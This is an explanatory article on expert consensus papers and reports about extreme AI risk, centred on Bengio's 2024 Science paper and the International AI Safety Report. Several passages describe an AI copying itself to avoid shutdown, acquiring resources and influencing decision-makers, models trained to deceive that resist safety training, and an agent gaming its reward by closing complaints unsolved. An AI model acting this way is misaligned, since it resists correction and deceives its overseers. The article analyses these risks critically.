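# Consensus papers and expert reports on extreme AI risk led by senior academics

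## What are consensus papers and expert reports on AI risk?

Consensus papers and expert reports on AI risk are documents in which groups of scientists tell governments and the public what they know, or believe, about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The best known have appeared since 2023, and the same few senior computer scientists are involved in most of them. The clearest example is Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal. He signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, is the first author of a 2024 paper on extreme risks in the journal *Science*, chairs the government-backed International AI Safety Report, and has co-chaired a United Nations scientific panel on AI since March 2026.

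### General-purpose AI, extreme risk and loss of control

Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Developers can build it into an AI agent, a system that carries out plans with little human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, as general-purpose AI, because researchers can adapt models of that kind to many jobs in biology.

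Extreme risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible harm from AI, such as mass death. For example, a person with no training in biology might follow an AI system's instructions to make a dangerous virus and start a pandemic. In the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) say outside auditors should check new models for the ability to give such help, among other capabilities. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

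Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers around the world to avoid a shutdown, leaving its operators unable to find and delete every copy. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues compare this to computer worms, which have spread this way for decades without any intelligence. They also describe a quieter route, in which companies and armies hand decisions to AI because human checking is slow and expensive and they would lose to rivals who skip it. Permanent loss of control would also be an extreme risk.

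### Four kinds of document

These documents differ a good deal in what a reader can safely conclude from them, though newspapers tend to report them all as "scientists warn".

An open letter is the simplest kind. On 30 May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as climate scientists, philosophers and a former president of Estonia. The organisation checked signatures by email or personal contact, so it can certify that these people signed, but little more. The 22-word sentence gives no probability, doesn't explain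 how extinction would happen and proposes no remedy, so somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign it alongside somebody who thinks extinction is likely. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of signatures can't establish that.

A consensus paper is a short paper stating positions that all its authors accept. The *Science* paper has 25 authors and runs to several pages, which leaves room to describe mechanisms and make demands. One demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The label "consensus" goes back to the first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, used the label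 when it announced that version in October 2023. The label means only that the 25 authors agree. Nobody polled the field, and a researcher who rejected the argument would probably not have become an author. Bengio and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers lack a consensus on how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

An expert report is a long review of existing research, written by appointed experts, usually for governments. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs at the request of the British government. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the first full edition as the work of 100 AI experts. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with comments from an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Such a report shows that appointed experts read the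 literature and that other experts criticised their drafts, but not that any one of them believes a given sentence. The 2026 report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. It also makes no policy recommendations, unlike the *Science* paper.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" as the reason for reviewing the research before it has settled. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The review is meant to inform that choice by setting out what researchers know so far and where the gaps are.

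The fourth kind comes from a standing international panel, which continues to exist between reports. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, and the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates. States certify the choice of members but not the findings, which are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members do not fully certify the findings either. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they describe the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and say they expect no member to endorse every point.

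So the more official backing a document has, the less it commits any individual to its contents. Everyone who signed the extinction statement endorsed all of it, but no government has. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, but a reader cannot attribute a sentence in its report to a particular member, let alone to that member's country. It is easy to mistake who has endorsed what when the same person appears in every document. The *Science* paper, which Bengio co-wrote, recommends that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI. Governments did not agree to that by backing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led.

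### The scientists who recur

Bengio and Hinton helped invent the technology they now warn about. They and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for breakthroughs in deep neural networks, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Neural networks are programs, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn from examples, and today's general-purpose AI is built from them. Some months after the *Science* paper came out, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in a *Press release* (2024) that Hinton would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work in the same area. In November 2025, Bengio became the first person with more than a million citations on Google Scholar, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*. Alberto Martín Martín, an information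 scientist at the University of Granada, called Bengio's track record outstanding but described raw citation counts as "crude metrics".

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing also holds a Turing Award, but for work on the theory of computation, including cryptography and pseudorandom number generation, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001). A warning addressed to rival governments also has wider influence when a leading Chinese scientist is among its authors. The University of Oxford, in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, presented Yao to journalists as China's first Turing Award winner.

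Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, owes much of that standing to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. According to Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*, 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. Dawn Song, also at Berkeley, has a background in computer security. The MacArthur Foundation, which awarded Song a fellowship, credits Song with helping to develop a method that protects sensitive information even after an attacker has broken through a system's first defences. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Song as the most cited scholar in computer security.

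The five have taken part in the documents as follows.

| | Extinction statement, 2023 | *Science* paper, 2024 | 2026 report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | signed | author | Chair | co-chair |
| Hinton | signed | author | Senior Adviser | no |
| Yao | not named in the press release | author | Senior Adviser | no |
| Russell | signed | author | Senior Adviser | no |
| Song | signed | author | no listed role | no |

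The Chair appoints prominent researchers as Senior Advisers to the writers. Two others from the 2026 list, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, now sit on the UN Panel. Amandeep Gill, who joined the advisory panel of Bengio's report in 2024 as the UN's technology envoy, now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

The honours bear on extreme risk to different degrees. Researchers in Song's field assume an intelligent opponent who looks for the weak point, which is fairly close to the problem of keeping control of software that works around its limits. Yao's theorems are less closely related. Bengio and Hinton know as well as anyone how neural networks learn. That helps somewhat in judging whether developers can predict what a network will do, but less in judging whether a terrorist could grow a virus or whether two governments would keep a treaty. None of the prize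 committees assessed forecasts. LeCun, who received an equal share of the 2018 award, neither co-wrote the *Science* paper nor contributed to the 2026 report.

### From preprint to United Nations report

The main events took less than three years.

- October 2023: Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors post the first version of what becomes the *Science* paper as a preprint, a manuscript that authors make public before a journal publishes it.
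- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agree to develop a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and the British government commissions Bengio to deliver it.
- May 2024: *Science* publishes the paper on 20 May, the day before a second summit opens in Seoul. Bengio's team publishes the interim report in the same month.
- January 2025: the first full International AI Safety Report comes out on the 29th, in time for a summit in Paris.
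- February 2026: the second full report follows on the 3rd, ahead of a summit in India, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel in the same month.
- July 2026: the UN Panel publishes its preliminary report on the 1st, five days before governments meet in Geneva for the first substantive session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

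These dates depended more on diplomacy than on the progress of research. The UN Panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report in under four months, which is a good reason to take the word "preliminary" literally.

### The climate model

When the British government named the advisory panel for Bengio's report in February 2024, it mentioned in passing that the report's guiding principles were inspired by the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (*International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*). People have compared these documents to the IPCC's ever since. The IPCC's member governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and its elected scientific leadership selects authors from these nominees to assess the published research. Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts, and government delegates then approve the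 summary line by line in a meeting with the authors, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. The authors must answer comments on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report.

Neither AI body asks governments to approve its text line by line. This protects the writers from political bargaining over wording, but it also means that governments have not endorsed the conclusions. The reports' authority therefore depends more on who the scientists are, how they were chosen and how they worked.

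In May 2023, Bengio and Hinton were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement on AI risk on a non-profit's website. By July 2026, Bengio was co-chairing a panel whose report the UN offered to every member state as a shared evidence base. How did governments come to treat the personal standing of a few scientists as official evidence, and was that warranted?

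## What does the 2024 Science paper argue, and who signed it?

Bengio and colleagues argue in a four-page *Science* paper that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should prepare now. Roughly the first third of the paper describes the danger, and the rest covers what researchers, companies and governments should do about it.

### How the argument runs

Bengio and colleagues begin with the race among companies to build generalist AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. They see plenty of room for further progress, writing that investment in training the most advanced models triples every year, while chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. They don't multiply these figures together, but the product implies that a developer who kept up with all three trends could increase the effective computing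 used for its best model roughly tenfold each year.

Bengio and colleagues add that technology companies have enough cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. In a note to the author's version, which they posted online, they cite the $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held at the end of 2022. They compare this with the cost of GPT-4, which the head of OpenAI had put at more than $100 million. At the top of the range, a company would therefore spend roughly all its savings on one model. With spending tripling annually, a hundredfold increase takes about four years and a thousandfold increase a little over six. That is a good reason to expect fast growth until about 2030, but not much beyond, unless revenue from AI starts to cover the cost of training.

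"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also argues that there is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and developers can copy a system millions of times. Games and protein folding are narrow tasks, so success at them doesn't show that AI will surpass people at everything. But the paper claims only that governments must take seriously the possibility of such AI "within this decade or the next", which even someone who puts the chance at one in ten can accept.

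The danger grows when companies make these systems autonomous, able to pursue goals and act in the world using computers and other tools. A criminal could deliberately give a system a harmful goal, but a careful developer could also do so by accident, and the authors give two reasons why. Developers train a system by rewarding it for doing well on some measure, and the measure rarely captures everything they want. For instance, a company that rewards a customer service agent for each complaint it closes may get an agent that closes complaints without solving them. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may do something quite different in a new one.

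People may be unable to control an AI system that has a bad goal. It might copy itself to avoid being shut down, win people's trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers. It might not need to do these things if people give it important roles. The authors think losing control could lead to an enormous loss of life or human extinction.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that hardly anyone is preparing for these risks. It estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. It credits China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with first steps on governance, but objects that the rules are often voluntary and leave out military systems and models still in development.

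### The weakest steps

Almost every step in the paper's argument contains a "may" or a "could". This makes the argument easy to accept, but a government that accepts all of it still doesn't know how worried to be.

The biggest leap in the argument is from an unintended goal to a dangerous one. An agent that closes complaints without solving them is a bad product, and its owner will switch it off. A system that threatened humanity would have to keep pursuing its goal in many different situations, recognise that people might stop it, and have the skill to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues explain how goals go wrong, but they give little reason to expect all of this together, and critics of extinction scenarios tend to reject the argument at this step. They cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively and found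 that safety training failed to remove the behaviour. That is decent evidence that developers might be unable to fix a bad goal once a model has it. It doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a goal, since the researchers put the behaviour there themselves.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung complains that warnings of extreme risk have typically come without systematic arguments, and tries to supply one. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, a much stronger claim than the *Science* paper makes. Dung therefore has to defend the premises that people can build AI capable of this, that incentives and coordination failures mean somebody will, and that making such AI safe is a hard technical problem. The *Science* authors believe something like each of these premises, but their argument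 only requires them to be plausible. A reader who seriously doubts one premise should reject Dung's conclusion but could still accept theirs.

The comparison with computer worms is also weaker than it seems. A worm is small and runs on ordinary machines, while a leading AI model needs a good deal of specialised hardware that somebody owns and pays for. An AI system would have to steal or rent that hardware without anyone noticing. A skilled enough system might well manage this, but then the argument depends on the system's skill, which the comparison with worms only illustrates.

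The argument that people may hand control to AI is stronger than the argument that AI may take it, because it doesn't assume that AI systems scheme or have hidden goals. In the 2023 preprint, the authors wrote that organisations "might be forced" to cut back on human checking or lose to their competitors. In *Science*, they wrote only that organisations may hand over important roles "in the name of efficiency", which is a weaker claim. A company that delegates for efficiency can change its mind when things go badly. If it delegates to survive, it can't reverse course without risking defeat unless its rivals do the same. Later in the paper, the authors return to competition and warn that companies, militaries and governments may seek an edge by delegating to AI with too little oversight. They don't say how far this has already happened, or at what point a government could no longer take a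 role back.

The 1 to 3% estimate comes from counts of publications. The author's version of the paper cites an online almanac of AI research and a 2022 study by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya. Acharya is also one of the paper's 25 authors. A share of publications is a poor measure of effort because it leaves out the work companies don't publish and depends on which papers the counters classify as safety. The real share of money or staff could be much higher or lower, but it would have to be many times higher to come near the third that the authors want.

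Bengio and colleagues assert that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends the principle behind this claim: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is a good reply to the commentators Price was answering, who forget it when they discuss AI. But it can't show that a particular measure is worth its cost, which also depends on how much of the risk the measure removes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as preparing for it, and preparation would remove a tenth of the risk. Preparing would then be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above one in a thousand. If preparation removed only a thousandth of the risk, the chance would have to be above one in ten. The paper estimates neither the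 chance of catastrophe nor how much of the risk preparation would remove, so its claim is plausible for cheap measures but unproven for expensive ones.

### What the authors demand

The demands are more exact than the argument for them.

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Governments should set requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability levels, and that relax if progress slows.
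- Developers of the most advanced systems should have to show, in a "safety case", that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.
- Outside auditors should have on-site access from the start of a model's development, with permission to inspect its inner workings and to train it further.
- The law should hold developers and owners liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This includes foreseeable harms from releasing powerful systems whose behaviour they can't predict.
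- For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear. They should also be ready to require security that can withstand state-level hackers.

Until such rules exist, the authors want companies to make "if-then" commitments, which spell out what a company will do if it finds a specific dangerous capability in a model.

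The one-third share seems to be a rough figure. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" describes it as comparable to funding for AI capabilities, but doesn't calculate how much money the research needs or could use well. It also counts many kinds of work towards the share, including work on bias, reliability in new situations and defences against cyberattacks, so a company could probably meet part of it by relabelling existing work.

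"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes safety cases for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that identifies what could go wrong and shows why the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write them. The paper proposes them for AI because existing tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't rule one out. A model that fails to break into a computer during a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. If regulators treat every model as safe until somebody proves otherwise, they will miss dangerous capabilities.

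But developers have to rely on the same tests. If nobody can reliably show that a powerful model lacks a dangerous capability, a strict regulator would have to refuse permission. The paper partly acknowledges this. It says that a safety case is easier to make for a system with limited capabilities, and that "extreme governance measures" would be necessary if making AI safe remains too difficult. For the most capable systems, then, requiring a safety case could amount to a ban until the science improves. Some readers would say that this is the purpose of the requirement, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

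Automatic triggers are politically the cleverest demand, because people who expect AI to stall have little reason to object to a rule that takes effect only if AI keeps advancing. But the triggers, too, depend on capability tests that the authors themselves call unreliable, which is why they ask for large safety margins.

### What governments have adopted since

By late 2026 governments had adopted parts of this, though seldom in the form that the authors wanted.

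The European Union has come closest to the auditor access proposed in *Science*. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models and that access can extend to source code. However, the office has to ask for access, while Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors present from the start of development. The office also prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if those fail, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. Bengio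 and colleagues deserve little credit for these powers, since their paper already cited the EU's AI Act.

The United States has arrived at something like licensing in an odd way. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for oversight (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). About ten days later the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic episode. Anthropic had to pull its two most powerful models from the market, and by the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

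The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The progressive Center for American Progress, which agrees with the foundation on little else, uses similar terms in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A government has now done two things that the *Science* authors said governments must be ready to do: it has made release depend on its approval, and it has halted a deployment. But the authors wanted companies to know in advance which capabilities would trigger which requirements. The American test is classified and concerns cyber capabilities, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the administration still had not published the framework in October. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, nearly the opposite of an automatic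 trigger. The interventions also concern the release of finished models, while the authors wanted power over development as well.

Governments have done less to meet other demands. None appears to have imposed the one-third share. The AI Office can order a developer to make changes once it has identified a breach or a serious systemic risk, so at that stage the regulator has to make its case first, whereas the authors wanted the developer to do so. Fines also differ from liability because they don't compensate the people a model has harmed.

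### The 25 authors

Nineteen of the authors are computer scientists, and six come from other fields.

| Based in | Computer scientists | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dawn Song, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell | Daniel Kahneman (psychology), Ashwin Acharya (AI policy) |
| Canada | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jeff Clune, Tegan Maharaj, Sheila McIlraith | Gillian Hadfield (law) |
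| Britain | Philip Torr, Atılım Güneş Baydin, David Krueger, Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann | none |
| China | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Lan Xue (public policy), Qiqi Gao (political science and law) |
| Israel | Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Yuval Noah Harari (history) |
| Germany | Frank Hutter | none |

Mindermann also had a post at Mila, the Montréal institute where Bengio works. The group is international but less widely spread than the list of countries suggests, since 13 of the 25 come from Berkeley, Toronto and Oxford, and none worked in Africa, Latin America or India. None is a biologist, although the dangers listed include pandemic pathogens and biological weapons.

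Three of the four scholars in China held roles at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue headed it, Yao chaired its academic committee and Zhang sat on that committee. The institute translated the whole paper by Bengio and colleagues into Chinese and introduced it as the work of three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Hinton and Yao), followed by Kahneman and the institute's own scholars. This presented the paper to Chinese readers as partly Tsinghua's work, which probably made it harder for them to dismiss as a Western worry.

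Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, and Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on how people make judgements, were famous for work outside AI. Neither was an expert on how neural networks behave. Kahneman's research is relevant to why people neglect unlikely disasters, but the paper's argument doesn't draw on it.

The last two of the paper's 25 authors, Brauner and Mindermann, were junior researchers who served as corresponding authors, and asterisks mark their equal contribution. Bengio's place at the head of the list is weak evidence that he drafted the text, because the authors differ so much in seniority. Most of the famous names are better evidence of who endorsed the paper than of who wrote it.

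Kahneman died in March 2024, after approving the manuscript that came out of peer review but before the last edits. When Bengio and colleagues announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a member of the team recalled in the discussion that they had checked academic norms before keeping Kahneman's name. The same person believed that the other authors hadn't had another round of approval for the final edits either, which is ordinary practice in publishing. The authors therefore agreed on the substance of the paper, but perhaps not on every word.

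Several authors declared ties to companies or to organisations with a stake in AI policy. In the author's version, Bengio and colleagues disclose that Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and that Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. Abbeel is an investment partner at AIX Ventures, a fund that backs AI start-ups. Krueger was a research director for the British government's Foundation Model Task Force in 2023 and joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, in 2024. Strict rules may hurt an investor in AI start-ups but give a board member of a policy group more influence. The paper's demand that developers pay for the harm their models do has no obvious commercial motive.

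### From preprint to journal

The first version came out on 24 October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit, and had 24 authors. The journal version kept all 24 and added Darrell, a Berkeley specialist in computer vision.

The main argument stayed the same between the preprint and the *Science* version, and the demand for a third of research budgets was already in the preprint. The title changed from "AI risks" to "extreme AI risks", and the focus of the text changed accordingly. In the preprint, hosted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the authors mention misinformation and discrimination as harms that are already evident, and insist that dealing with present and future harms is "not a question of either/or". They cut that passage from the *Science* version, but kept a warning about social injustice and added a call for research on bias. Critics often accuse people who warn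 about extinction of neglecting present harms, and the cut gives that criticism slightly more support.

Most of the additions concern governance. In October 2023 the authors wanted regulators to have access to models before deployment. By May 2024 they wanted outside auditors involved from the start of development. They also called for safety cases and automatic triggers, which the first version lacked, though a later revision of the preprint already said that companies should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. A call to be ready to "pause development" became a call to be ready to halt development and deployment. The authors also corrected the preprint's claim that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. By the time they published in *Science*, they could cite an American executive order and the EU's AI Act, and they said only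 that AI's frameworks were "far less developed".

A small edit to the abstract affects how readers should understand the word "consensus". In the author's version, Bengio and colleagues call it a "consensus paper" but admit that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. In the version printed in *Science*, they drop the label and mention a lack of consensus only about how to manage the risks. The admission about how the risks arise may have been cut to save space, but it was the more important of the two, because a field that agrees on how a danger arises and disagrees only about remedies is in a much better position than one that disagrees about both. The paper's own argument is also weakest in explaining how a badly specified goal would lead to a catastrophe.

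### The launch

Publicity for the paper again used the consensus label. On the eve of the Seoul summit, the University of Oxford announced an "expert consensus paper" in which 25 leading AI scientists told world leaders that they were not doing enough. The announcement did not mention any lack of consensus. The Vector Institute in Toronto noted in *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) that five of the authors were its own researchers. Its president said that the recommendations would be under consideration at a forum in South Korea that week.

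Oxford's press office went further than the paper in several places. It said that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers, although 24 of the same 25 people had published a list of priorities seven months earlier. It referred to "Nobel laureates" when the group included only one; Hinton became the second in October. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* says that uncontrolled progress could end in a large loss of life or extinction, but the press office wrote of "a very real chance" that it would. The paper asks developers to keep risks within acceptable limits, while the press office described them demonstrating that their systems "cannot cause harm", a standard that no aircraft maker could meet.

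The press office supplied one useful comparison that isn't in the paper. The American AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million at the time, while the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, had $6.7 billion, or 670 times as much. Few people would defend so large a gap, whatever they think about extinction.

The paper also leaves much open, as quotations from individual authors show. Russell called it a demand for strict regulation instead of voluntary codes, and complained that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. Torr expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms if people proceed carefully, and named control of society by governments and industry as one of the biggest immediate risks. Harari said that humankind "seems hell-bent on self-destruction". Clune warned that a breakthrough in self-improving AI "could happen any month", while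 the paper refers to this decade or the next.

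## Who commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what it says?

The British government commissioned the report, which Bengio published in May 2024, and ruled out policy recommendations from the start. Bengio could decide nearly everything else in the text. In the same month, *Science* printed policy demands by Bengio and 24 co-authors.

### The commission

The British government announced the project on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit had agreed to support a review of research on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. The review was due before the next summit. Britain had commissioned Bengio as Chair and promised a secretariat to organise the work.

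It is less clear who chose Bengio. The UK government wrote in its account of the summit that its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had commissioned him, but announced in a press release on 2 November that countries had "agreed" he would lead the work. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio describes an international mandate that followed from a resolution by 30 countries. British ministers probably picked Bengio and the other delegations didn't object, which would be consistent with all three accounts. None of them mentions a shortlist, a vote or any criteria, whereas the IPCC elects its scientific leaders.

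The British announcement described Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, so his prestige and link to the UN evidently mattered. Officials also knew him already. In October 2023 he was one of eight experts who commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. Three of the others, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid, later became Senior Advisers to his report.

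Having a single Chair also suited the timetable, because thirty governments could easily have spent six months negotiating a list of chapters. The British government wanted first results in about six months, while the IPCC typically takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

But Bengio had already taken a public position. Nine days before the announcement, he and his co-authors had posted the preprint of the *Science* paper, which listed what governments must do. A researcher who thought fears of extreme AI risk were exaggerated had some reason to doubt that he would weigh the evidence evenly. His supporters could answer that most scientists of his rank, including LeCun, had taken a side by late 2023. That is roughly true, but it supports appointing two co-chairs with opposing views more than it supports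 appointing a single Chair.

The secretariat is part of the AI Safety Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's *Fourth progress report* lists the interim report as one of its own products. Bengio's institute, Mila, supplies the rest of the staff. For the 2026 report, nine people came from the British institute and five from Mila. The Crown owns the text, and each edition has a number in the department's research series.

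### The rules

On 1 February 2024 the British government published the names of the Expert Advisory Panel and the rules for the report. The rules, which take up 33 short paragraphs in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), divide the work as follows.

| | Who appoints them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | British government | decides the scope, the membership of the writing group and the final wording |
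| Writers | Chair | draft the text |
| Senior Advisers | Chair | direct, advise and support the writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | governments and international organisations | comment on drafts, at two or more meetings that the Chair leads |
| Secretariat | British government and Mila | helps recruit writers, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow |

The Chair and the secretariat must try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a nearly final draft, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. So a government's nominee can record an objection but can't block a sentence. On the day the rules came out, Bengio said in the UK government's press release that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing", but the rules only let them comment on the report.

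The rules have no procedure for appointing or replacing a Chair, and they don't require anybody to answer the panel's comments in writing. The secretariat may therefore have more influence than its title suggests, because it sorts the comments before the writers deal with them and, when there are hundreds, has to decide which ones look serious.

According to each edition, its writers collectively have full discretion over the content. This is true as far as governments are concerned, but within the team the Chair has the last word. The rules don't mention votes among the writers. A writer or Senior Adviser who loses an argument has no right to a footnote recording their disagreement, but is still named in the report and shares the credit for it.

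Bengio used his authority visibly in the 2025 report. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that beat its predecessors at programming and scientific reasoning. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) added a Chair's note, in which he warned that the trend behind these results could have "profound implications for AI risks". The note was useful because the report would otherwise have been out of date on the day it appeared. It also put his own reading of new evidence before the chapters that the whole team had written.

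The Chair's appointments are harder to fault, because they suggest he wasn't looking for uniform agreement. Sören Mindermann, a corresponding author of the *Science* paper, became Scientific Lead of the interim and 2025 reports, so two of that paper's authors held senior positions. But only four of the interim report's 26 Senior Advisers had signed the paper. The others included Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had worked on science policy in the White House.

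The people who commissioned the report barred it from making policy recommendations. Bengio writes on his website that it makes none "as requested". The ban makes it easier for governments with opposite policies to support the same text. It also formally separated Bengio's role as Chair from his advocacy. In May 2024 he could call for licensing in *Science* while staying silent about it in the interim report. Still, the Chair can influence what policymakers worry about by choosing which risks get a chapter.

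Pouget and colleagues complain that the British government "unilaterally established" the procedures and gave the Chair full editorial control. The government maintains that the Chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both could be right, because the government announced the panel and published the rules on the same day, so the members probably had little time to do more than accept a British draft. Pouget and colleagues call such limitations inevitable in a new and urgent project, and they praise the interim report for its sobriety. One of the co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had also helped write the interim report.

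### An Irish objection

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has an appendix on page 86 headed "Differing views". Both entries are objections from Ciarán Seoighe, one of the panel's 32 members. Seoighe was a senior official at Science Foundation Ireland, the state agency that funded Irish research.

In one entry, Seoighe calls the general tone "excessively negative". The text says that the future of AI is not predetermined, but Seoighe thinks its language might leave readers feeling that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that this could weaken its effect on policymakers. The complaint is more about persuasion than accuracy, and Seoighe doesn't name a risk the writers overstated or a study they misread.

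In the other entry, Seoighe wanted later editions to examine how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people rely on, and to discuss regulation as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to cover human-rights assessments, in which a developer checks how a system could affect people's rights before building or releasing it. He called the absence of these assessments "a significant omission".

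Under the rules, the Chair kept his text and the dissent went in the back of the document. A minister who read only the executive summary would have learned that the experts disagreed on several questions, but not that Ireland's nominee disliked the tone of the whole report.

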